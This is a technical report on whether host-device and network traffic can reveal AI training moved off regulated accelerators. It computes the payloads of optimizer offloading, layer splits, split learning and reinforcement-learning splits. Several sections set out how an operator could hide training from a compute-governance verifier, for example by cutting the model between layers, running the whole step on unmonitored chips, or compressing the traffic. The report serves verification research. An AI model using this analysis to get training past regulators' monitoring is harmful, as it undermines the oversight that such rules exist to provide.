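# Host-device and network traffic as evidence of offloaded AI training

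## Training steps, offloading and the links between processors

Offloading, in AI training, means moving part of a training run's data or computation from AI accelerators (graphics processors, or GPUs, and similar chips) to other processors, usually the CPU in the same server. Engineers do it to save memory. It also matters for how governments could check compliance with rules on AI training, because an operator whose accelerators are monitored could move some of the work to unmonitored processors. The accelerators would then have to exchange data with those processors, either as host-device traffic (between an accelerator and its server's CPU, the host) or as network traffic between machines. A record of that traffic might reveal the offloading.

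### One training step

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers. Training adjusts these numbers in repeated steps. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the traffic that training generates, divides each step into four phases.

In the forward pass, the model takes in text cut into word fragments called tokens. Each layer transforms the output of the layer before it, and the last layer predicts the next token at every position. The intermediate values are called activations. The backward pass starts from the prediction error and works back through the layers to produce a gradient for every parameter, which is the rate at which the error would change if that parameter changed. A full batch of text rarely fits in memory, so the accelerators process it in portions and add up the gradients. In Avesani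 and colleagues' example with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, a single GPU processes one batch of 524,288 tokens in 16 portions. The weight update, or optimizer step, happens only after the last portion.

The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. With *g* for the gradient, *w* for the weight, and *m* and *v* for the two averages, the update is (leaving out a correction that matters only early in training):

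- m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
- v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
- w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ are constants a little below 1, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Each weight's update needs only its own gradient and stored values, so this phase takes little computation. The forward and backward passes take roughly six operations per parameter for every token, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its training software. GPT-3 was trained with batches of about 3.2 million tokens, so these passes took about 19 million operations per parameter per step, compared with about a dozen for the Adam update.

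### Bytes per parameter

Large models usually train in mixed precision. The forward and backward passes use 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each, and the optimizer step uses 32-bit numbers, which take 4. *GoCkpt* (2025), a paper on saving the state of training runs, gives numerical stability as the reason. A weight changes very little in one step, and in the common 16-bit format BF16, a change a thousand times smaller than the weight is lost to rounding. The optimizer therefore keeps a 32-bit copy of every weight and makes a new 16-bit copy from it after each update.

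*10Cache* (2025), a paper on memory management in training, gives the full count per parameter. The last column applies it to a model with 70 billion parameters.

| Stored item | Bytes per parameter | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Weights, 32-bit copy | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's average of the gradient | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's average of the squared gradient | 4 | 280 GB |
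| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

Published totals vary with what they include. *MegaTrain* (2026) puts the minimum at 12 bytes per parameter, or 840 GB for the same model, because it leaves out the 32-bit copy of the weights. Some systems also store less optimizer state. *LLMQ* (2025), which describes training on consumer graphics cards, allots about 42 GB to optimizer state for a 7-billion-parameter model, or 6 bytes per parameter, compared with 12 in the table.

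The size of activations, by contrast, depends on the amount of text being processed. The tensor (block of numbers) that passes from one layer to the next holds B × T × d values, where B is the number of text sequences, T is their length in tokens and d is the width of the model. For a GPT-2-sized model with 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens and a width of 768, Avesani and colleagues calculate that each tensor takes up about 50 MB, compared with 256 MB for the model's gradients. But the accelerator has to keep many activations until the backward pass reaches them, and when GPT-3 was trained, its activations needed more than five times as much memory as its weights.

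### Why engineers offload

One of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs has 288 GB of memory, so the 1,120 GB in the table would nearly fill four of them before storing any activations. Mixture-of-experts models make the problem worse because they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token but must keep all of them in memory. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 685 billion parameters per token, but training it requires storing weights, gradients and optimizer state for all 685 billion. At 16 bytes per parameter, that is about 11 TB. NVIDIA calls this the "memory wall" and says each way around it uses up another resource: spreading the model over more accelerators uses communication bandwidth, recomputing activations uses arithmetic, and offloading to the CPU's memory uses bandwidth on the link to the CPU.

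CPU memory is plentiful by comparison. NVIDIA's current specifications for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, list 20.7 TB of memory on the GPUs and up to 54 TB on the CPUs. The optimizer state is the obvious thing to move to CPU memory, because it accounts for 12 of the 16 bytes and isn't used during the forward and backward passes. The best-known scheme, ZeRO-Offload, also moves the update calculation to the CPU, as *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026) explains.

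On a small scale, offloading can determine whether a model can be trained. The basic version of the *LLMQ* software could train a model of half a billion parameters on a 16 GB card but ran out of memory at 1.5 billion. *LLMQ* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model fits with lower-precision storage and with optimizer state, activations and even gradients moved to the host, using 54 GB of the host's memory. Larger systems also use offloading. *Graph-based CPU Offloading for TorchTitan Frontier Model Training*, from the developers of the widely used PyTorch training library, reports tests of offloading activations alone on eight H100 GPUs. On ordinary dense models, this freed 10% of peak memory while reducing training speed by less than 1%, and 33 to 38% while reducing it by about a fifth. Honest operators therefore routinely produce heavy traffic between accelerators and CPUs.

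### The links, from the chip outward

Manufacturers often quote bandwidth with both directions added together, but a given tensor travels only one way. The time a transfer takes therefore depends on the one-way bandwidth, which is half the combined figure.

PCI Express (PCIe) is the general-purpose connection inside a server that joins the CPU to accelerators, storage and network cards. A modern GPU typically uses 16 PCIe lanes. At that width, Avesani and colleagues give the bandwidth of PCIe 6.0 as about 128 GB/s in each direction. TechSpot gives the same 128 GB/s for the older PCIe 5.0 because it adds both directions together. PCIe 8.0 aims for 1 TB/s, also counting both directions, and its final specification should arrive by the end of 2028.

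Some NVIDIA designs use a faster host link, NVLink-C2C, between CPU and GPU. On Vera Rubin it runs at 1.8 TB/s, seven times the speed of PCIe 6.0 according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026) notes that the 1.8 TB/s counts both directions and is double the 900 GB/s of the earlier Grace Hopper chips. Two GPUs share each CPU, so each GPU can count on only half that bandwidth when both are busy.

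NVLink without the suffix connects accelerators to one another, including all 72 GPUs in the NVL72 rack. NVIDIA now lists its bandwidth as 3 TB/s per Rubin GPU, but Tom's Hardware reported 3.6 TB/s when the company presented the system in January 2026. Converge Digest gives 1.8 TB/s for the previous generation, Blackwell.

Traffic leaving the rack goes through network cards onto InfiniBand, a dedicated high-performance network, or Ethernet. Both can use remote direct memory access, in which a card reads and writes another machine's memory with little work by either machine's CPU. A variant called GPUDirect accesses the accelerator's memory directly, so data can leave a server without being stored in the CPU's memory. NVIDIA lists 0.45 TB/s of network bandwidth per Rubin GPU.

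The last kind of link connects the data center to outside networks. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe 100 Gbit/s as typical for a link at a data center's edge. At eight bits to the byte, that is 12.5 GB/s each way, and a large site can have many such links.

| Link | Joins | Both directions | One direction |
|---|---|---|---|
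| PCIe 6.0, 16 lanes | accelerator and host CPU | 256 GB/s | 128 GB/s |
| NVLink-C2C (Vera Rubin) | one CPU and two GPUs | 1,800 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| NVLink 6 (Rubin) | accelerators in a rack | 3,000 GB/s per GPU | 1,500 GB/s per GPU |
| InfiniBand or Ethernet (Rubin) | servers and racks | 450 GB/s per GPU | 225 GB/s per GPU |
| One 100 Gbit/s line | data center and outside world | 25 GB/s | 12.5 GB/s |

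Traffic that crosses the building's boundary is called north-south, and traffic between machines inside is called east-west. Sources differ on how to classify traffic to the data center's own storage. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, counts it as east-west, while Avesani and colleagues count it as north-south because it leaves the training cluster.

A link also carries more bytes than the payload, the tensor that has to be sent. PCIe's packet headers and checks add roughly 5 to 10% on large transfers. The method of exchange can add more. One standard technique is to pass pieces of the data around a ring. When eight GPUs each hold a 256 MB gradient and combine the gradients this way, each GPU sends 2 × 7/8 × 256 MB, or 448 MB.

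### Provers, verifiers and ungoverned processors

Rules on AI development often refer to computing power because, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures and have had no independent technical way to check them.

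Proposals for such checks involve two parties. The prover operates the hardware and declares what it is used for, and the verifier, who does not trust the prover, checks the declaration. In the version that Cankaya and colleagues work on, the prover wants to show that no undeclared workloads ran on a cluster. The prover does not trust the verifier either, because it has model weights and trade secrets to protect.

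A governed processor is a chip whose use such a rule or agreement monitors or restricts. No regime is likely to cover every processor, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a size threshold for data centers is hard to set, because distributed training can combine many small amounts of compute into one large workload. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that a verifier who does not know which devices took part in a run cannot tell whether the reported measurements are complete. They mention the PCIe connection to the CPU as one way data could bypass limits on chip-to-chip links, though probably at a lower speed.

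Offloading the optimizer step would barely change the operation count on the governed chips, because 19 million operations per parameter would remain there. But the optimizer state and the weight update would move off those chips, so a record of the governed chips alone would no longer show a complete training run. The backward pass, itself a sign of training, would still run on them. The concern grows as more of the training step moves elsewhere.

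### Five premises

The argument for using traffic as evidence is that a prover cannot offload a substantial part of training from governed processors without leaving a trace that the verifier can read, so if there is no trace, no such offloading took place. This argument depends on five premises.

1. **Offloaded work forces data across a link.** Processors with separate memories have no other way to share a calculation, which makes this the safest of the five. It leaves open which data and which link. The first depends on the split point, the place in the step where work passes from one processor to the other. The second depends on where the ungoverned processor sits: a CPU in the same server involves only the host link, while a machine at another site also puts traffic on the lines out of the building.

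2. **The amount is large and predictable.** The 16-bit gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model come to 140 GB, and anyone who knows the parameter count and the number format can work that out beforehand. A verifier who has only the prover's word for the parameter count is worse off.

3. **Someone the prover cannot deceive can measure it.** NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for PCIe and NVLink traffic, but Ansari notes that their designers meant them for debugging and that firmware can reach them. Network taps, separate devices that copy or record what passes through a link, would avoid relying on the prover's chips. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), they would be very difficult to install at the level of single chips; between servers they are more practical and may reveal less. That leaves the host link, where most ordinary offloading happens, as one of the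 hardest places to get a trustworthy reading.

4. **It can be told from ordinary traffic.** Operators offload to save memory, load data, save copies of their models and exchange gradients between accelerators. A large byte count is consistent with all of these, so the verifier needs something more specific, such as timing, direction or a match with the declared work.

5. **Compression cannot make it negligible without spoiling the training.** Engineers compress gradients to cope with slow networks, and the compression ratio (uncompressed size divided by the size sent) can be high. At a ratio of 100, the 140 GB above would become 1.4 GB per step. That is about a ninth of a second's traffic on a 100 Gbit/s line and about a hundredth of a second's on PCIe 6.0, so the same compressed payload could stand out on one link and disappear on another.

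## What data must cross when part of a training step is moved

The first premise is true in a basic sense, but the amount of data that must cross depends on where the training step is split. For the same model, it can range from a few megabytes to tens of terabytes per step.

### A reference case

To compare split points, take a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192. It trains on 4 million tokens per step, and its weights, gradients and activations cross links as 16-bit values. The shape is realistic: the models in the *MegaTrain* experiments include Qwen2.5-72B, which has the same number of layers and the same width. Most of the arithmetic uses three sizes:

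- A full set of weights, or of gradients, is 140 GB.
- The activation tensor that passes from one layer to the next is 4 million × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 65.5 GB.
- The text itself, at 4 bytes per token, is 16 MB.

The size of the weights depends only on the number of parameters, while the size of the activation tensor depends only on the number of tokens and the width. An average layer here has 875 million parameters, or 1.75 GB of weights, and the activation tensor it produces is 37 times as large. The two would be the same size at about 107,000 tokens per step.

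### Moving the optimizer step

In ZeRO-Offload, the CPU performs the Adam update, so the GPU sends it the gradients and receives new 16-bit weights. Each step moves 2 bytes per parameter in each direction, or 280 GB in total in the reference case. *ZeRO-Offload* (Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2021) argues that no scheme for offloading these stored values can transfer less data.

They represent the training step as a graph. Some nodes stand for stored data: the 16-bit weights and gradients, the 32-bit weights and Adam's two averages. Others stand for calculations, such as the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update. An edge between two nodes shows that data flows from one to the other, and its weight is the number of bytes that flow in one step. With P for the number of parameters, a set of 16-bit values weighs 2P and a set of 32-bit values weighs 4P. Dividing the work between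 GPU and CPU means sorting the nodes into two groups, and the traffic is the total weight of the edges that run between the groups. The argument then has five steps:

1. The forward and backward passes need far more arithmetic than a CPU can supply, so both stay on the GPU and count as one node.
2. Every node now lies on a loop. Weights feed the passes, the passes produce gradients, gradients feed the update, and the update produces new weights. Dividing a loop into two groups cuts at least two edges. Each weighs at least 2P, so the minimum is 4P.
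3. Separating the 32-bit data from the update would cut an edge of 4P as well as one of at least 2P, for a total of 6P or more. The 32-bit data therefore has to sit with the update.
4. Both passes use the 16-bit weights, so the edge between the weights and the passes weighs 4P. Cutting it would also bring the total to 6P, so these weights stay on the GPU.
5. Only the gradients and the update remain. Moving both to the CPU frees the most memory, leaving the GPU with 2 of the original 16 bytes per parameter.

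The minimum applies to complete sets of values in their usual formats. Ren and colleagues note that an operator who offloads only part of the stored data needs less traffic. For instance, moving the optimizer step for half of the parameters would require 140 GB of traffic. Every edge in the graph also has a fixed size, so the graph does not rule out a shorter encoding of the same data.

Real systems can also transfer more than the minimum. *SuperOffload* (2025), a system for NVIDIA chips that combine a Grace CPU with a Hopper GPU, sends 32-bit values. It found that sending 16-bit values and converting them on the CPU took about twice as long as converting them on the GPU and sending the larger values. With 32-bit values in both directions, the reference case would transfer 560 GB. *SuperOffload* also keeps the optimizer state for some parameters on the GPU, which slightly reduces the total.

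A byte count alone does not show which processor performed the update. If the CPU only stores the gradients and the GPU fetches them back for its own update, 280 GB also crosses the link. Using the CPU only for storage can even produce more traffic than moving the update to it. L2L, an earlier system, keeps most of the training data in CPU memory and brings each layer to the GPU when it is needed, including for the update. Ren and colleagues put its traffic at 28 bytes per parameter, seven times that of ZeRO-Offload. In the reference case, that would be about 2 TB per step.

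In a large cluster, the 280 GB is spread over many links. ZeRO-Offload first averages the gradients across the GPUs, and each GPU then sends only its own share to a CPU. The total doesn't depend on the number of GPUs, so with 1,000 GPUs, each would send 140 MB and receive 140 MB per step. The total grows if several copies of the model each send a complete set of gradients to a central machine. Ten copies of the reference model would exchange a total of 2.8 TB per step. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* applies this arrangement to Llama 3.1 405B, for which each copy sends about 810 GB per step and receives the same amount.

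### Keeping the weights off the chip as well

ZeRO-Offload leaves the 16-bit weights on the GPU. Other systems store them in CPU memory and send them to the GPU as the calculation needs them. DeepSpeed, the open-source library that includes ZeRO-Offload, offers this as a setting. According to its developers, this setting lets a single 32 GB GPU train models with up to 40 billion parameters, compared with 13 billion without it.

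*MegaTrain* loads each layer's weights onto the GPU for the forward pass and discards them after use. The GPU saves activations only at intervals, so the backward pass needs the weights once to recompute the missing activations and again to compute the gradients. The gradients go to the CPU, which updates the weights in its own memory. *ZeRO-Infinity* (2021) gives the same count for systems of this type: three loads of the weights and one transfer of the gradients, or 8 bytes per parameter. For the reference case, that is 560 GB. The saved activations stay on the GPU, so the number of tokens does not affect the traffic.

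This holds as long as the whole batch fits through the GPUs at once. Otherwise they need the weights again for each portion, or micro-batch. Yin and Qian (2025), in *GreedySnake*, give formulas for systems that finish one micro-batch before starting the next. These systems recompute activations one layer at a time, so two loads of the weights per micro-batch are enough. The running total of the gradients, which they keep in 32-bit form, also travels to the GPU and back. With k micro-batches the traffic per step is:

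- weights: 2k × 2P bytes
- gradients: (2k − 1) × 4P bytes

For the reference case with 16 micro-batches, this gives 4.5 TB of weights and 8.7 TB of gradients, about 13 TB altogether.

Yin and Qian's system takes all the micro-batches through one layer before moving on to the next, so the weights cross only twice and the gradients once. That brings the 13 TB back down to 560 GB, but the activations of nearly every micro-batch have to leave the GPU after each layer and return for the next. In their example, a 65-billion-parameter model of width 8,192, the activation tensor of a micro-batch has 134 million values and a layer has 805 million weights, so the new order reduces total traffic. It might not in the reference case with 16 micro-batches, because each would have 250,000 tokens and an activation tensor of 2 billion values, more than twice the number of weights in a layer.

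Traffic in these systems scales with the model's size, but it ranges from 8 to nearly 190 bytes per parameter in these examples. To predict it, a verifier needs to know the parameter count, the number of micro-batches and the order of work.

### Moving the backward pass

A prover might also move the backward pass, so that the governed chips run only forward passes, as they would when serving users. But a host CPU could hardly handle that work. *SuperOffload* puts the arithmetic speed of the Hopper GPU at about 330 times that of the Grace CPU beside it. The prover would need other accelerators that the rule doesn't cover.

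The backward pass starts from the activations that the forward pass produced, so these have to cross. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) counts them for a standard design. If the software saves everything the backward pass uses except some large intermediate results of the attention calculation, each layer needs 34 bytes per token per unit of width. Software can recompute the omitted results with little extra computation (2.7% more operations for GPT-3). The reference case would then send 34 × 4 million × 8,192 × 80 bytes, or about 89 TB per step.

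The software can also save only the input to each layer and recompute the rest, which needs 2 bytes in place of 34. This reduces the payload to 65.5 GB × 80, or about 5.2 TB, but the receiving accelerator must then hold a copy of the weights and repeat the forward pass through every layer before it can compute gradients. *ZeRO-Infinity* counts two operations per parameter per token for a forward pass and four for a backward pass. The receiving accelerator would perform all six, as many as if it trained the model alone. The 5.2 TB would let it recompute different layers at the same time but would save no arithmetic. It would avoid most of the forward pass only if it received the full 89 TB.

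In either version, the gradients end up on the second accelerator, which can perform the update and return 140 GB of new weights. Far more data therefore leaves the governed chips than arrives. An honest operator who stores activations in CPU memory produces a different pattern, because each stored byte crosses the host link twice per step, once in each direction (*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, 2026).

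These payloads grow with the amount of text. Liaw and Chen (2025), in *Analysis and Optimized CXL-Attached Memory Allocation for Long-Context LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained a 12-billion-parameter model on two GPUs with saved activations in CPU memory. CPU memory use rose linearly as they lengthened the sequences from 512 to about 32,000 tokens, and again as they increased the number of sequences. *SuperOffload* describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose weights, gradients and optimizer state take up 112 GB, while the activations for a sequence of a million tokens take up 2 TB.

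### Cutting the model between two layers

Much less data crosses if each side runs both the forward and backward passes for its own layers. Suppose the governed chips hold layers 1 to 40 and other accelerators hold layers 41 to 80. In the forward pass, the output of layer 40 crosses once. In the backward pass, the gradient with respect to that output, which is the same size, crosses once in the other direction. Each side then updates its own weights, so no weights or parameter gradients have to cross.

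The reference case needs about 66 GB each way, or 131 GB in total, less than half the traffic of ZeRO-Offload. Avesani and colleagues derive the same rule for models split across several GPUs in this way, and show that dividing the batch into micro-batches changes when the transfers happen but not their total size.

The formula does not include the number of parameters, so a mixture-of-experts model with ten times as many parameters and the same width would send the same amount of data across this boundary, though it would send ten times as much under ZeRO-Offload. The size of the payload also does not show how much work has moved. Cutting after layer 10 produces the same traffic as cutting after layer 70, although the governed chips do about an eighth of the work in one case and seven eighths in the other.

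In split learning, a technique for training on private data, a client that owns the data runs the first few layers and a server runs the rest. *TL++* (2026) states that the amount of communication for each training example is proportional to the size of the activations at the cut, and contrasts this with methods in which communication grows with the number of parameters. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant in which the client also keeps the last layers. The client can then compute the prediction error without sending the server the correct answers, which for a language model are the training text.

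With two cuts, the data crosses twice in each direction. In the reference case this comes to 131 GB each way, close to ZeRO-Offload's 140 GB, so a verifier who knew only the totals could confuse the two. But under ZeRO-Offload the other processor performs about a dozen operations per parameter in each step, while with two cuts it could be doing nearly all of the training.

### Repeating the whole step elsewhere

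The fewer activations the governed chips send, the more the other side has to recompute. If they send the input of every tenth layer, the 5.2 TB falls to about 0.5 TB. If they send only the input of the first layer, the other side could compute all of that data from the text, because the input is a table lookup for each token.

The payload is then at most the text, 16 MB per step, and even that could come from a different source. The other accelerators perform all of the roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per step. If the run had begun on governed chips, the other accelerators would also need one copy of its current state, which is 840 GB for the 32-bit weights and Adam's two averages. After that, the governed chips contribute nothing, and the traffic on their links has no connection with the training. Better counters or taps on those links would not help, so a verifier would have to find the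 other accelerators to discover this training.

### Splitting reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, can be split between generating answers and updating weights. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure rates them, and the optimizer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Many operators run generation and updates on separate groups of machines. The generators send text to the trainer, and the trainer sends back new weights.

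*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a real run of this type on machines in many locations. Generation made up most of the computing, and consumer graphics cards could do it. If the governed chips do the generation, they supply much of the computing but run only forward passes, and the incoming weights distinguish them from chips that serve users. If they do the updates instead, they run complete training steps, while the generation happens unobserved on other chips.

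Four million tokens of text come to about 16 MB, while the weights, if the trainer sends all of them, come to 140 GB for every generator that holds its own copy of the model. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the same calculation for an 8-billion-parameter model, which needs about 16 GB per generator per step. In the synchronous designs that *When Shards Fly* (2026) examines, the trainer and the generators stop work until every generator has installed the complete new weights.

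The amount of traffic observed also depends on where it is measured. With ten generators, the trainer might send 1.4 TB per step, but AuroraRL sends each update once per region, to a machine that forwards it to the others there. A link between sites could then carry one copy while the links within a site carry several. Ruan and colleagues cite Composer 2 as a large-scale example of training across regions. This model from the coding-tool company Cursor has 1.04 trillion parameters, and its reinforcement learning used GPUs in three regions. One full copy of its weights in 16-bit form would be about 2 TB.

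Trainers send every weight by convention, however, and could send the generators only the weights that changed. Reinforcement learning changes the weights in very small steps, with a learning rate around a hundred times lower than in the main stage of training, and most of the changes disappear when the trainer rounds the weights to 16 bits. Ruan and colleagues found that one step altered only 1.85% of the 16-bit weights of Qwen2.5-72B. At that rate, the trainer would send 1.3 billion new values for the reference model, or 2.6 GB plus a record of their positions. *AReaL-DTE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that files with only the changed values of a 30-billion-parameter model took up 2.5 to 2.9 GB, compared with about 44.5 GB for the full set.

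This result also qualifies the argument of Ren and colleagues. Half of their 4 bytes per parameter is new weights returning to the GPU. In reinforcement learning, that half can shrink to a small fraction of its size without losing information.

### Which payloads follow model size

The table lists the payload per step in the reference case, seen from the governed chips. The second row assumes a single micro-batch.

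| Work on the other side | Data out | Data in | Size depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer step | 140 GB | 140 GB | parameters |
| Optimizer step, with weights stored there | 140 GB | 420 GB | parameters, micro-batches |
| Backward pass and update, from layer inputs | 5.2 TB | 140 GB | mainly tokens, width, layers |
| Half of the layers | 66 GB | 66 GB | tokens, width |
| Everything | 16 MB or less | none | tokens |
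| Updates in reinforcement learning | about 16 MB | 140 GB per generator, or a few GB of changes | parameters, generators, share of weights changed |

Traffic is therefore proportional to model size only in the first two rows, where the governed chips still run the forward and backward passes. When the model is split between governed and other chips, the main payload scales with the amount of text. In reinforcement learning, weight traffic scales with model size only if the trainer sends complete copies. A verifier who looks for 4 bytes per parameter is testing for one kind of offloading and would need to look for different amounts of traffic to detect the others.

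The first premise also needs narrowing, because work on other processors forces data across a link only if the governed chips contribute to the same training run. A complete and accurate record showing no such traffic would rule out a shared run, but the prover could still be training a model entirely on other hardware.

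## How fast the data crosses: average rates, bursts and link capacity

Moving the optimizer step of the 70-billion-parameter reference model sends 280 GB across links in every training step. Whether that is a heavy load depends on how long a step lasts and how many links share the data. The second premise, that the traffic is large and predictable, therefore concerns four quantities:

- **Volume per step** is the number of bytes that cross.
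- **Average rate** is that volume divided by the duration of the step.
- **Peak rate** is the speed at which bytes move while a transfer is under way.
- **Share of capacity** compares either rate with what the link can carry.

A large cluster transfers a great deal of data, and bursts can reach the link's full speed, but the average rate on each accelerator's host link can be less than a thousandth of its capacity.

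### The average rate when the optimizer step moves

Let P be the number of parameters, B the number of tokens per step and N the number of chips. Let F be a chip's peak speed in operations per second and u the fraction of that speed that goes into useful training work.

1. The forward and backward passes take about six operations per parameter per token, so a step needs 6PB operations.
2. The chips together perform NFu useful operations per second, so the step lasts 6PB/(NFu) seconds.
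3. The payload is 4P bytes, counting gradients out and new weights back.
4. Dividing the payload by the duration gives 2NFu/(3B) bytes per second for the cluster, or 2Fu/(3B) for each chip.

The average data rate per chip depends only on the chip's useful speed and the number of tokens per step. The parameter count cancels out because a model twice as large has twice as many gradients to send but takes twice as long to compute them. The number of chips also cancels out because extra chips shorten the step but add host links that share the load.

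Suppose the reference model trains on 1,024 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of the peak that *SuperOffload* lists for NVIDIA's Hopper GPU. A step of 4 million tokens then lasts 4.1 seconds. In that time, each chip sends 137 MB and receives 137 MB, an average of 33 MB/s each way. A 16-lane PCIe 5.0 link can carry 63 GB/s each way, so the traffic uses about 0.05% of its capacity.

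With 32,768 tokens per step, the rate rises to 8.1 GB/s per chip, or 6.5% of the link. An operator would be unlikely to spread such a small batch over 1,024 chips, because each would get only 32 tokens. Eight chips would process the batch in 4.3 seconds, about as long as 1,024 chips would take to process 4 million tokens, and each of the eight would exchange 35 GB in that time. Small training jobs therefore load their host links far more heavily than large ones.

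Measurements on single GPUs show the same independence from model size. *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (Yang and Wen, 2026) reports the smallest batch at which one layer's backward pass takes as long as sending its gradients to the CPU and updating its weights there. That batch size hardly changed between layers of 77 million and 878 million parameters.

The formula also gives the total traffic for a whole training run, because each operation adds 2/(3B) bytes. With B at 4 million tokens per step, a dense model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would send about 1.7 exabytes (1.7 million TB) across its host links. This total does not depend on the size of the model or the number of chips.

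### Which inputs a verifier would need

Of the three inputs, the chip's peak speed is public. The useful fraction u varies within limits. It lies between 31% and 40% in the training runs that *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* reports. Inefficient offloading can lower it considerably. *SuperOffload* reports that a Hopper GPU running the older ZeRO-Offload sat idle for 40 to 50% of each step. This idle time lengthens the step and so lowers the average data rate.

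Tokens per step are much harder to estimate, because the operator chooses them and the published examples below differ by a factor of 4,000. The number can also change during a run. In one run on Olmo-core, the Allen Institute for AI's training software, the batch grew in stages from about 1 million tokens to 25 million. If the optimizer step had been on the CPUs, the average rate would have fallen to a twenty-fourth of its initial value at constant computing speed, with no change in the model or the hardware. Batch size has a practical ceiling, called the critical batch size, beyond which a larger batch makes less progress per token. The Olmo-core developers cite experiments in which this ceiling started low, rose quickly and then levelled off.

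For mixture-of-experts models, the rate has to be multiplied by the ratio of total to active parameters, because the payload depends on all the parameters but the computation depends only on those each token uses. NVIDIA gives that ratio as 18 for DeepSeek-V3. With 4 million tokens per step on the reference case's chips, a model with that ratio would average about 1.2 GB/s per chip.

The table applies the calculation to published systems. The two Olmo-core runs kept the optimizer on the GPUs, so their rows show the traffic that offloading it would have produced. The *SuperOffload* row uses 32-bit values because the system sends values in that format, and the *MegaTrain* row includes the weights that system streams to the GPU. The last column compares traffic in the busier direction with the link's rated one-way speed.

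| Case | Tokens per step | Useful operations per second per chip | Average rate per chip, both directions | Share of host link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 4 million | 400 trillion | 67 MB/s | 0.05% (PCIe 5.0) |
| Same chips, small batch | 32,768 | 400 trillion | 8.1 GB/s | 6.5% (PCIe 5.0) |
| Olmo-core, 70 billion parameters, 7.4 billion active | 16.8 million | 853 trillion | 323 MB/s | 0.3% (PCIe 5.0) |
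| Olmo-core, 1.2 trillion parameters, 58 billion active | 67 million | 858 trillion | 175 MB/s | 0.1% (PCIe 5.0) |
| *SuperOffload*, one GPU | 16,384 | 600 trillion | up to 49 GB/s | 5% (NVLink-C2C) |
| *MegaTrain*, one GPU, 7 billion parameters | 162,700 | 285 trillion | 2.3 GB/s | 0.4% (NVLink-C2C) |

The 1.2-trillion-parameter model has 17 times as many parameters as the other Olmo-core model, but it would put about half as much traffic on each link because of its larger batch. A verifier therefore cannot infer a model's size from the average rate, but could infer it from the volume per step if they could tell where one step ends and the next begins.

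*MegaTrain* also provides measurements for checking the step-time formula. For its 7-billion-parameter model with sequences of about a thousand tokens, the formula predicts a step of 26 seconds, and the measured time was 27. With a single sequence of 524,000 tokens, it predicts about a minute, but the step took more than 14 minutes. The formula's six operations per parameter leave out the work of comparing tokens with one another in attention, which grows with the square of the sequence length. The payload stayed the same, so the average rate fell from 2.3 GB/s to about 70 MB/s. The formula therefore overstates the average rate for long sequences, here by a factor of 15.

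### When the data crosses more than once

The derivation assumes ZeRO-Offload's arrangement, in which each share of the averaged gradients crosses a host link once per step. Other arrangements can make the rate much higher.

Suppose the 1,024 chips hold 128 copies of the model, with eight chips to a copy, and every copy sends its complete gradients without averaging them first. Each chip then exchanges 35 GB per step, or 8.5 GB/s, 128 times the rate in the reference case. The formula still works if B is the number of tokens one copy processes (31,250 here) instead of the number in the whole batch.

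Gradients can also cross several times within a step. Maurya, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Optimizer States*, measured PCIe traffic on a server with four H100 GPUs while the DeepSpeed library trained a 20-billion-parameter model with its optimizer on the CPUs. They had expected gradients only to leave the GPUs during the backward pass, but found that DeepSpeed also fetched the running total of the gradients from CPU memory, because the GPU adds far faster than the CPU. The earlier example with 16 micro-batches and 13 TB per step, in which the weights also cross, would average 3.1 GB/s per chip on the reference cluster.

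Number formats matter less. Sending 32-bit values both ways doubles the reference rate to 133 MB/s.

A verifier who knows the chips and the batch size can calculate a firm minimum rate for transferring a complete optimizer step uncompressed. The actual rate could be a hundred times higher, depending on how the operator arranges the copies and micro-batches.

### Peak rates and overlap with the backward pass

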